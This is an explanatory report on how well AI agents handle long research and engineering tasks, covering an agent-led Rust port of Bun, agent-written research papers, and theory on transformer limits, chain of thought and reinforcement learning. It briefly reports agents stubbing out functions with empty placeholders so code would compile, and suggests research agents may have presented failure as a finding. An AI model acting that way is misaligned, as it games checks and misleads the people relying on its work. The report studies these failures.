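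They also lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

The researchers repeated the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget and spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. It improved on the earlier run by finding real data to test its ideas on, but its experiments were weak and it made no new contribution.

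Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without people, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their choices. No human researchers were tested under the same limits. The original papers took months, and a capable researcher given six days might also have had a paper rejected. But lack of time can't explain why the agents gave up good ideas on the first day and left money unspent.

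The instructions may explain part of the result. They required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that the project had failed, which could have encouraged them to present failure as a finding. The researchers also couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

AI research is also an unusual job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how far AI can automate remote work more broadly, using paid freelance projects. Its original results date from October 2025, before any of the agents in these experiments existed, so they are a poor guide to current performance.

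### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and small mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, has a compiler that rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun into Rust. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

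The work went through several stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. For every agent that wrote code, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning.
3. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 agents at a time fixed them.
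4. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and repaired the failures. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. Model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, though he works for Anthropic and nobody has tested the estimate. He also says that Anthropic has shipped the Rust version in Claude Code since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found support for this in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained a version of Bun that had not yet been released.

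Several things made such a large project manageable. The old program was a complete specification, so the agents never had to decide what Bun should do. Its tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without changes, and they made more than a million checks. Each failure also pointed to a particular place in the code.

The work was also easy to divide. The Zig files averaged about 370 lines, and agents translated many of them in parallel. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time. Later stages were harder to divide because the parts had to work together, but the port still doesn't demonstrate a one-year time horizon.

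Sumner supplied much of the judgement. He chose Rust, decided to translate everything at once and monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When he asked them to make the code compile, they began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders, which let the code compile but left the program useless. He stopped this by changing the reviewing agents' instructions.

Despite a million checks, the port introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before a change and broke after it. The team has since fixed them all. One arose because the agents put a necessary step inside a Rust command that runs during development but is removed from the released version of a program, so the step never ran for users.

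### What happens inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research is done by agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days.

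All of OpenAI's figures are self-reported, and an AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

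Technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict METR's trend. He calculates that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which fits METR's own findings on messier tasks. But the gap could also reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If they give agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate at any given task length will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

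*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic. METR's main estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. It had unusual access to the company, but the public version of its report leaves out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions.

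A doubling of speed is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed. If agents do a share f of the work s times as fast and people do the rest at the old pace, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

When f is one half, the result approaches 2 as s grows but never exceeds it. Agents that did all the engineering almost instantly could therefore nearly double the pace of research in which engineering had taken half the time, without choosing any research directions. The formula leaves out computing power, which also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run.

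### Length, vague goals and missing checks

A long research project can be hard because it is long, because its goal is vague or because nothing confirms that the result is right. Comparing different kinds of work helps to separate these difficulties:

| Work | Human time | Goal | Check during the work | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games | minutes | unstated | after every level | near-perfect |
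| Bun port | a year for three people (estimate) | exact | compiler and tests | finished, with 19 regressions |
| OSWorld 2.0 office tasks | 1.6 hours (median) | stated, but may change | very little | 42% fully completed |
| Research questions | months | partly open | AI reviewers | both papers rejected |

The lack of a check on the work looks like the most serious of the three problems. Agents coped with great length in the Bun port and with an unstated goal in the games, but in both cases they had frequent, reliable feedback. They did worse on office tasks that take a person less than two hours, where they had little to confirm that the work was right. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task with a clear instruction but no automatic test.

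This comparison is rough, because the models differed and an expert watched the Bun agents. Task length also causes some failures by itself. The research agents acknowledged rules early in the project and later ignored them, and office agents forgot conditions in their instructions. But the research agents made their most damaging decisions within the first day, before they had used much of their time.

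The agents did get some feedback. Their AI reviewers kept rejecting the papers, much as the tests kept failing in the Bun port. But an agent can fix a failed test by changing the code it points to, whereas a reviewer who says that the data are too artificial to support the conclusion is asking for a different experiment, and perhaps a different idea. The agents treated that kind of criticism as if it, too, needed only a local fix.

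Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if an AI reviewer can reliably recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts as reinforcement learning rewards to train agents to do such research. The experiment can't show whether current reviewers are good enough for this, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about them.

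## Does the transformer architecture set a limit, and do tools remove it?

The transformer architecture sets a limit that mostly doesn't apply to agents. If a widely held mathematical conjecture is true, a transformer that must answer immediately can't solve large enough versions of some fairly simple problems. Writing out intermediate steps removes that limit for every problem an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time, and an external memory removes it entirely.

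These results describe what some transformer could compute, but training may not produce that transformer. Models from 2024 and 2025 lost track of simple puzzles after 20 or 30 steps even when they wrote everything down. Tools fix much of that problem. They help less with open-ended research, where agents ran their code well but chose the wrong experiments.

### One pass through the network

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a list of a thousand swaps describes how the cups move. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time. A transformer that must answer immediately can't do this, because it has the same number of layers however long the list is. It could instead find the combined effect of each pair of swaps in parallel, then of each group of four, and so on. That takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million, so a long enough list would still need more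 rounds than the network has layers.

Researchers make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, and it measures how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results, which mostly concern three classes of problem:

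- AC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of reasonable size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. An example is whether a list of votes contains at least one yes.
- TC⁰ also allows gates that detect a majority. It includes the question of whether more than half the votes are yes, which no AC⁰ circuit can answer for lists of every length.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. An example is whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C".

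Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. They assumed that the numbers inside the network have roughly log n bits for a text of length n, which is enough to record a position in the text. A fixed-depth circuit can compute each layer, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a fixed-depth circuit can compute the whole pass. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

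Most researchers believe that P is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can solve the facts-and-rules problem in one pass for inputs of every size. But the limit applies only to exact answers on large inputs, and those inputs may have to be very large. If each round of combining swaps took one layer, forty layers would be enough for about a trillion swaps.

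Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from the transformer's parallelism, which also made it successful. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel, so developers can train it on enormous amounts of data. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits, and call this the parallelism tradeoff. Their proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as every reasoning model and agent does.

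### Writing out the steps

Each token the model writes gets its own pass through the layers, so writing a thousand tokens allows about a thousand times as much sequential computation as writing one. In the cups example, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much different numbers of steps add.

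| Written steps for an input of length n | What becomes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Counting a majority |
| About log n | Little, if anything | None known |
| About n | Following any machine with a fixed number of states | The ball and cups |
| About n² | Some searches through networks | Whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Facts and rules |

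The proof for P makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of rules. For each step, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. There is no actual tape, so the transformer has to reconstruct the symbol it needs:

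1. It adds up the moves so far to find the machine's current cell.
2. It finds the last step at which the machine was on that cell.
3. It reads off the symbol the machine wrote then.

For instance, suppose the machine writes 1 in its starting cell and moves right, then writes 0 and moves left. The two moves cancel, so the machine is back at its starting cell, where it last wrote 1.

The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design. The number of steps can also be impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² is a million steps and n³ is a billion.

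No fixed allowance of steps is enough for every problem in P. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that even a slightly larger allowance always makes some new problems solvable. Let CoT(r) be the set of problems that transformers can solve in about r written steps, where r is any reasonable function of n that is at least n. Then for every ε > 0,

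CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

The symbol ⊊ means the set on the left is strictly smaller. For example, a transformer can solve some problems in n² steps that it cannot solve in n^1.9 steps.

Earlier work implied that r⁹ steps can solve problems that r steps cannot. Le and colleagues prove the same for r^(1+ε) steps by contradiction. They suppose that going from r to r^(1+ε) steps gains nothing, then take a problem solvable in r^(1+2ε) steps and pad its input with meaningless symbols. Relative to the longer input, the same number of steps counts as only r^(1+ε), so by assumption r steps would be enough. Relative to the original input, that is r^(1+ε) steps. Repeating the argument extends the supposed equality to r⁹, which contradicts the earlier result.

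A cap on the tokens an agent may write is therefore also a cap on the problems it can solve without tools.

### Adding a memory

These proofs assume the model can look back at everything it has written, but a real context window has a fixed size. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, notes that a model with a fixed window is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. That number is extremely large, but some calculations need more states than the model has.

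Schuurmans removed this limit by connecting Google's Flan-U-PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, to an outside memory without changing the weights. In each cycle, simple software fetched an instruction from memory, filled in any stored values it mentioned and sent it to the model. The software then searched the reply for updates, such as "i += 1", and stored them.

The instructions described a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program if it has enough time and memory. The machine has 15 states and two symbols. For example, when it reads 0 in state A, it writes 0, moves right and switches to state B. Two of the 30 combinations of state and symbol lead to the same instruction, so Schuurmans had to test only 29 prompts. The model answered all 29 correctly, and he had set it to always give the same reply to the same prompt, so the simulation would stay correct however long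 it ran.

He deliberately kept the outside software too weak to be computationally universal by itself, but he later conceded in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) that needing such software weakened the result.

An agent that can read and write files has a similar memory, so in principle it can compute anything that a computer can. But this ability doesn't require reasoning, since a lookup table with 29 entries could replace the language model in Schuurmans's experiment and compute exactly the same things. Even in this small role, the model needed carefully worded prompts and did not reliably follow "if–then–else" instructions. Schuurmans had no success with some other models.

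### What a network can express and what it learns

The TC⁰ limit holds for every setting of a transformer's weights, so training cannot overcome it. The result about P shows only that suitable weights exist for each problem, not that training can find them.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports an experiment in which trained models showed the predicted limit. The models had to combine a series of rearrangements, like following the cups in a shell game. When they didn't write out steps, their accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing among five options.

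Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is connecting such theorems to the behaviour of trained models. For now, the theorems support few conclusions about general reasoning in agents.

### LeCun's error argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, has a different objection to models that produce one token after another. He would replace them with systems that plan using a learned model of the world. His argument is that if each step has a probability e of going wrong and ruining the answer, then the chance of getting through n steps is

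(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of success would be about 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000, so long answers would almost always fail.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody can repair them. Repair makes an enormous difference. If the agent catches and fixes a share c of its errors, the chance of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))^n

| Errors caught and fixed | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
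|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

LeCun's argument is still partly right, because success still falls exponentially with task length. To do equally well on a task ten times as long, an agent has to cut its rate of uncaught errors to a tenth. But the argument gives no reason why that rate can't fall. By this formula, the rate must halve each time the length of task that an agent completes half the time doubles, and METR has found that this length has doubled every seven months or faster.

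The amount of repair also depends on the work. The agents in the Bun port had a compiler and tests to expose most mistakes, while agents doing long office tasks had few such checks.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. It underestimates the share of error-free runs if errors cluster, and overestimates it if errors become more likely as the record grows longer.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

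In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves,

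T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and twenty take 1,048,575.

The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around ten disks, even when the prompt included the solution method. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed. The Apple researchers saw this as evidence of a fundamental limit in such models.

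Critics objected that the test required the models to write out every move. At ten tokens a move, 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, more than the models of the time could produce. The objection is fair for the largest puzzles, but ten disks would take only about 10,000 tokens. Critics also found that another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of characters across a river, is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The test had counted these cases as failures.

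Performance can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets 99.9% of moves right, LeCun's formula gives it an 88% chance of solving a seven-disk puzzle, a 36% chance with ten disks and almost no chance with thirteen, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. But this doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

Others reran the test with code tools. A model with such tools can solve the Tower of Hanoi with a short program:

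```python
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print(start, "->", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is equally short for three disks or thirty, and models that could write code solved sizes they had failed to solve without it. This suggests that much of their difficulty was in carrying out the method without mistakes. Few people could make the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks without a mistake either. The result is weaker evidence that the models could discover a method, because this program appears in many textbooks.

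The models in the dispute are several generations old, so the exact point of collapse is out of date. GPT-6 Astra has completed unfamiliar games with levels that can take dozens of exact moves, without a code interpreter. But it saw the board after each move and could correct its record, whereas a model that writes a list of Hanoi moves gets no such feedback.

### How long models keep track without tools

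In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured the same weakness in twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.5. In their main test, the model has to turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. Repeatedly swapping any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order always works, so the model mainly has to keep an accurate record of the current order.

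GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten swaps, 34% of those that needed thirty and under 10% of those that needed more than fifty. Guo and colleagues define a model's "deterministic horizon" as the number of steps at which its accuracy falls to 50%. This horizon was between 19 and 31 steps for the main group of models.

They found that a constant error rate didn't fit GPT-4o's results. Their model has the error rate rise with each step d:

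error rate at step d = 0.02 + 0.001 × d

This gives about a 10% chance of completing 50 steps, compared with 36% if the error rate stayed at 2%. LeCun's formula is therefore too optimistic for this kind of task. By the same calculation, GPT-4o could complete only about two steps with 95% reliability. But the researchers chose the numbers to fit the results, so the good fit is not an independent test.

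They then tried several forms of help on puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No help | 17–42% correct |
| Encouragement to reason at greater length | 0.6–1.2 points better |
| Being told the number of swaps needed | 3.6–6.9 points better |
| Extra training on 5,000 worked solutions (one small model) | 0.9 points better |
| Access to a program that solves the puzzles | 76–94% correct |

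Guo and colleagues believe the weakness comes from the architecture. As the written record grows, attention spreads over more of it, and the current state becomes harder to pick out. In the open models they examined, accuracy was lower when attention was more widely spread. But both change as the puzzles get longer, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

The theory is also evidence against a strict architectural limit. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that some transformer could follow any fixed number of orderings without error by writing one step per swap. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a newer proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited written steps. Guo and colleagues probably measured a limit of these models as trained.

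The researchers' own results also suggest this. The model with the longest horizon was o3-mini, which is smaller than o3, and the researchers attribute this to how it reasons. They gave extra training to only one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which provides little evidence of what more training could do for a larger one. The newest model they tested was Claude Opus 4.5, and they ran the reasoning models only at medium effort. Later models may well have longer horizons.

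The large gain from the tool also needs careful interpretation, because the program found the complete solution and the model only had to enter the puzzle correctly and copy out the answer. Most of the remaining failures were formatting or copying mistakes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison gives an upper limit on how much a tool could help.

### Why writing a program helps

An agent rarely has a ready-made solver for its problem, but it can often write one. Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that tools enlarge the set of solutions a model can reach.

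Their formal proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a random but fixed string of m bits for each input. A model that can query the box gets the string with certainty. A model without access has to guess, so

P(solution without tool) = P(solution with tool) × 2^(−m)

With 256 bits, the chance of guessing correctly is effectively zero. The proof is sound, but it demonstrates a lack of information more than a limit on reasoning, because nobody could deduce the contents of such a box. Lin and Xu present the box as an idealised version of a real hash function, a standard procedure that scrambles data. But a model could in principle calculate a real one by writing out every step.

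Their argument about length is more relevant to agents. Suppose a problem requires checking ten million numbers. A program can do this with a loop that takes a few dozen tokens to write, while a model that checks each number in text needs at least ten million tokens. For any limit on length, some problems can be solved by a program that fits within it, even though the written-out calculation would not fit. Le and colleagues' theorem makes this more serious because it shows that some long calculations have no shortcut.

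But a short program can produce a long output. The Hanoi program for twenty disks prints more than a million moves, which would overflow most context windows. The harness has to save such output to a file and let the model read only the parts it needs.

Lin and Xu tested these ideas on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning to train it to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, then gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard competition problems, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Compared with the text-only model, it solved an additional 15.4% of the problems at least once, but failed on 1.8% that the text-only model solved.

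Some of this gain may come from the training, because the text-only model was the original Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning without tools does little to expand which problems a model can solve given many attempts, but researchers dispute this. The token limit also favoured the model that could replace long calculations with code.

The interpreter helped with more than calculation. On the problems least suited to computation, the model with tools was still about 9 percentage points ahead. In one problem, it guessed from a simple example that the answer was √3, tested the guess numerically on other cases, and then turned to an algebraic proof. In another, it reduced a geometry problem to an equation and wrote a program to search for solutions.

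Using the tool more didn't necessarily lead to better answers. When Lin and Xu adjusted the training to reward earlier use of code, the average number of rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed the same.

### Does the program's work count as the agent's reasoning?

When an agent gets the right answer by running a program, we can credit either the agent or the program. The case for crediting the agent is that it usually does most of what we would call reasoning in a person. It decides what to calculate, puts the problem in a form a computer can handle, writes the program and judges the result. The Python interpreter contained nothing specific to the competition problems. Lin and Xu describe this as "thinking with" tools. Similarly, a mathematician who uses a computer to test a conjecture still gets credit for the proof.

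A model's reasoning is also hard to separate from the external aids it uses. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 300 papers and concludes that LLM reasoning is a family of behaviours shaped partly by external memory and the structure of the task. Even a chain of thought is a written record that the model reads back. Excluding everything outside a single pass through the network leaves only the TC⁰ machine, which nobody uses as an agent.

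The case against tools removing the limit is that a tool can supply the ability a test is meant to measure. Guo and colleagues' solver did all the searching, so a score of 94% is almost no evidence of whether the model could plan a sequence of swaps. Anand and colleagues warn more generally that improvements may come from things like retrieval or benchmark design, without any gain in general reasoning. An agent that relies on ready-made tools also has nothing to fall back on when a problem doesn't fit any of them.

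Both answers are reasonable, depending on where the method came from. If the agent devised the method for a problem it hadn't seen before, as Astra did in the maze game, the reasoning is the agent's even though a computer did the arithmetic. If a person built the method into a solver, most of the credit belongs to that person. The Hanoi program lies between these cases, because the model wrote it but had probably seen it many times in training. A tester could find out how much the model understands by changing the puzzle's rules so that the textbook program no longer works, then checking whether the model can write a new one.

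## Does training teach new reasoning or only draw out what the model already had?

Training does some of both. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among steps it could already have taken. Given hundreds of attempts, a model often solves about as many problems without this training as with it. But a long problem can require hundreds of good choices in a row, so a model that makes each one more reliably can solve problems it would otherwise almost never solve.

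### Filling in between examples

Some critics say language models only interpolate, meaning they fill in gaps between their training examples and fail on anything further away. This is hard to test on a commercial model, because outsiders don't know what it trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models from scratch on data they controlled completely.

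In these tasks, the model transforms short strings of letters using two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes out the intermediate string before the answer.

| Test problems | Reasoning and answer both correct |
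|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| One familiar and one unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| Unfamiliar operation only | 0% |

The most striking result is in the second row, where models that had practised both operations failed when they had to move the first letter twice in a row, the one combination missing from their training. Models trained on only one order of the two operations wrote the wrong intermediate string every time they were tested on the other order. They still reached the right answer because the two operations give the same result in either order.

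Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights all behaved in much the same way.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. With high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The formula gives weaker support than it appears to, because it sets only an upper limit on the error. When Δ is 1, that limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so even a perfect score would be consistent with it.

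The experiment shows that a transformer can learn step-by-step reasoning as a rigid habit, but it is less clear that large models learn it the same way. Training on only two operations does little to teach a network the general idea of applying any operation to any string, whereas large models are trained on an enormous variety of procedures in many combinations.

To check this, the researchers fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion, and found the same decline on altered tasks. Before fine-tuning, both models had answered at random, which suggests that the problems did not explain the operations in terms the models understood, so the models had to learn the operations from the examples alone. Such narrow training may itself produce a narrow habit. The experiment doesn't show what a large model does when it can try things out and see the results,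 as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games.

Anand and colleagues list poor performance on unfamiliar problems among the failures that recur across the research they surveyed, so it is not confined to toy models. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the small models recovered quickly once about 0.015% of their fine-tuning data came from the missing kind of problem. Even so, needing this repair counts against the model by Chollet's standard, because a person had to notice the gap and supply the examples.

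### One attempt or 256

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to do more than imitate, because it rewards correct results rather than resemblance to existing text. To test this, researchers compare the trained model with its base model, the same network before reinforcement learning. They usually measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Over 256 attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is

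1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%

If training raises the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 60%, pass@1 is thirty times higher, but pass@256 barely improves because it was already close to 100%. If the base model had no chance of solving the problem and training made it solvable, both measures would rise. A gain at pass@1 that disappears at large k therefore suggests that the base model could already find the solution, but rarely did.

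In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

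Training even seemed to remove some abilities. In one run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model search more efficiently within the limits of its base model. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, and much of the later research responds to it.

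The standard training algorithm helps to explain the result. It scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the rewards on exactly the problems beyond its reach. Even if each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all eight fail 85% of the time.

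### Longer training, better scoring and a teacher

Three replies to Yue and colleagues have been influential.

The first is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reports that a small model trained for much longer than usual on a wider mix of tasks solved some problems that its starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

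The second reply is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess at random, but a model that reasons badly can still score well when k is large.

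*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead at large k. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends partly on how well that model spots flawed arguments.

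Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read some of the reasoning themselves. For each model, they checked 25 of the hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On the much harder AIME, they found one for five of six problems that the base model solved, leaving out an ambiguous case, and for four of six that the trained model solved. They saw the same overall pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing probably explains some of the base models' success, but not all of it.

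Cai and colleagues gave the third reply, which is to help the model with problems it can't solve. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts each problem up to 256 times, which shows which problems it solves rarely or never.
2. It trains on worked solutions from a teacher to 20 problems near that boundary.
3. Ordinary reinforcement learning then makes the new methods more reliable.

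The method was tested on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by half a percentage point.

This shows that the base model's limits are not fixed, but the new ideas came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model could exceed its base model's limits by learning from a stronger model's reasoning. The method is a practical way to improve a small model, but it provides less evidence about how a model could surpass every available teacher.

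### A few hundred better choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked at which parts of a model's answers had changed through training. They started with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Reinforcement learning had raised its single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

If the training only made likely answers more likely, adjusting the base model's probabilities directly should have the same effect. The researchers raised the model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled the results to add up to one. An answer that had been twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. On an easier mathematics test, this sharpening raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning had raised it to 84.4%. Sharpening gave no consistent gain on the AIME problems. The method only approximates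 the sharpened probabilities, and many of its long answers ended in repetition, so a better version might raise scores more.

Zhang and colleagues then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

The trained model almost always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but using a fixed rule to insert that word lowered the score to 4.5%. The trained model had evidently learned something about when to check, as well as the habit of checking.

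A count of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because a correct proof and a wrong one can share most of their words. The 4% figure is therefore weak evidence that the training taught the model very little. The answers in this experiment averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 choices per answer, and each one changes what the base model writes next.

After 256 attempts, the combined system had solved 67.5% of the problems, while the base and trained models had each solved about 61%. Its lead was statistically significant over the trained model but not quite over the base model. The trained model's choices may therefore help on more problems than it can solve itself, perhaps because it has lost some of the base model's variety.

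### When better odds become a new ability

There is also a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model anything new. Lin and Xu cite a theorem, known as the "invisible leash", that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts can never find a solution that the base model has zero probability of producing.

The theorem is correct but rules out very little. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it has some chance of writing any text, including a proof nobody has thought of. (Software that discards the least likely tokens can reduce that chance to zero.) The useful question is whether the chance is large enough to matter in practice.

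A simple calculation shows how much this depends on length. Suppose a solution needs 50 good decisions in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. Its chance of getting them all right is

0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶

or about one in a quadrillion. If training raises the success rate for each decision to 95%, the chance becomes

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7%

The base model could already do every step easily, so in one sense the training only drew out what was there. But no practical amount of repeated sampling from the base model would have produced the solution, while the trained model can find it in a few dozen attempts.

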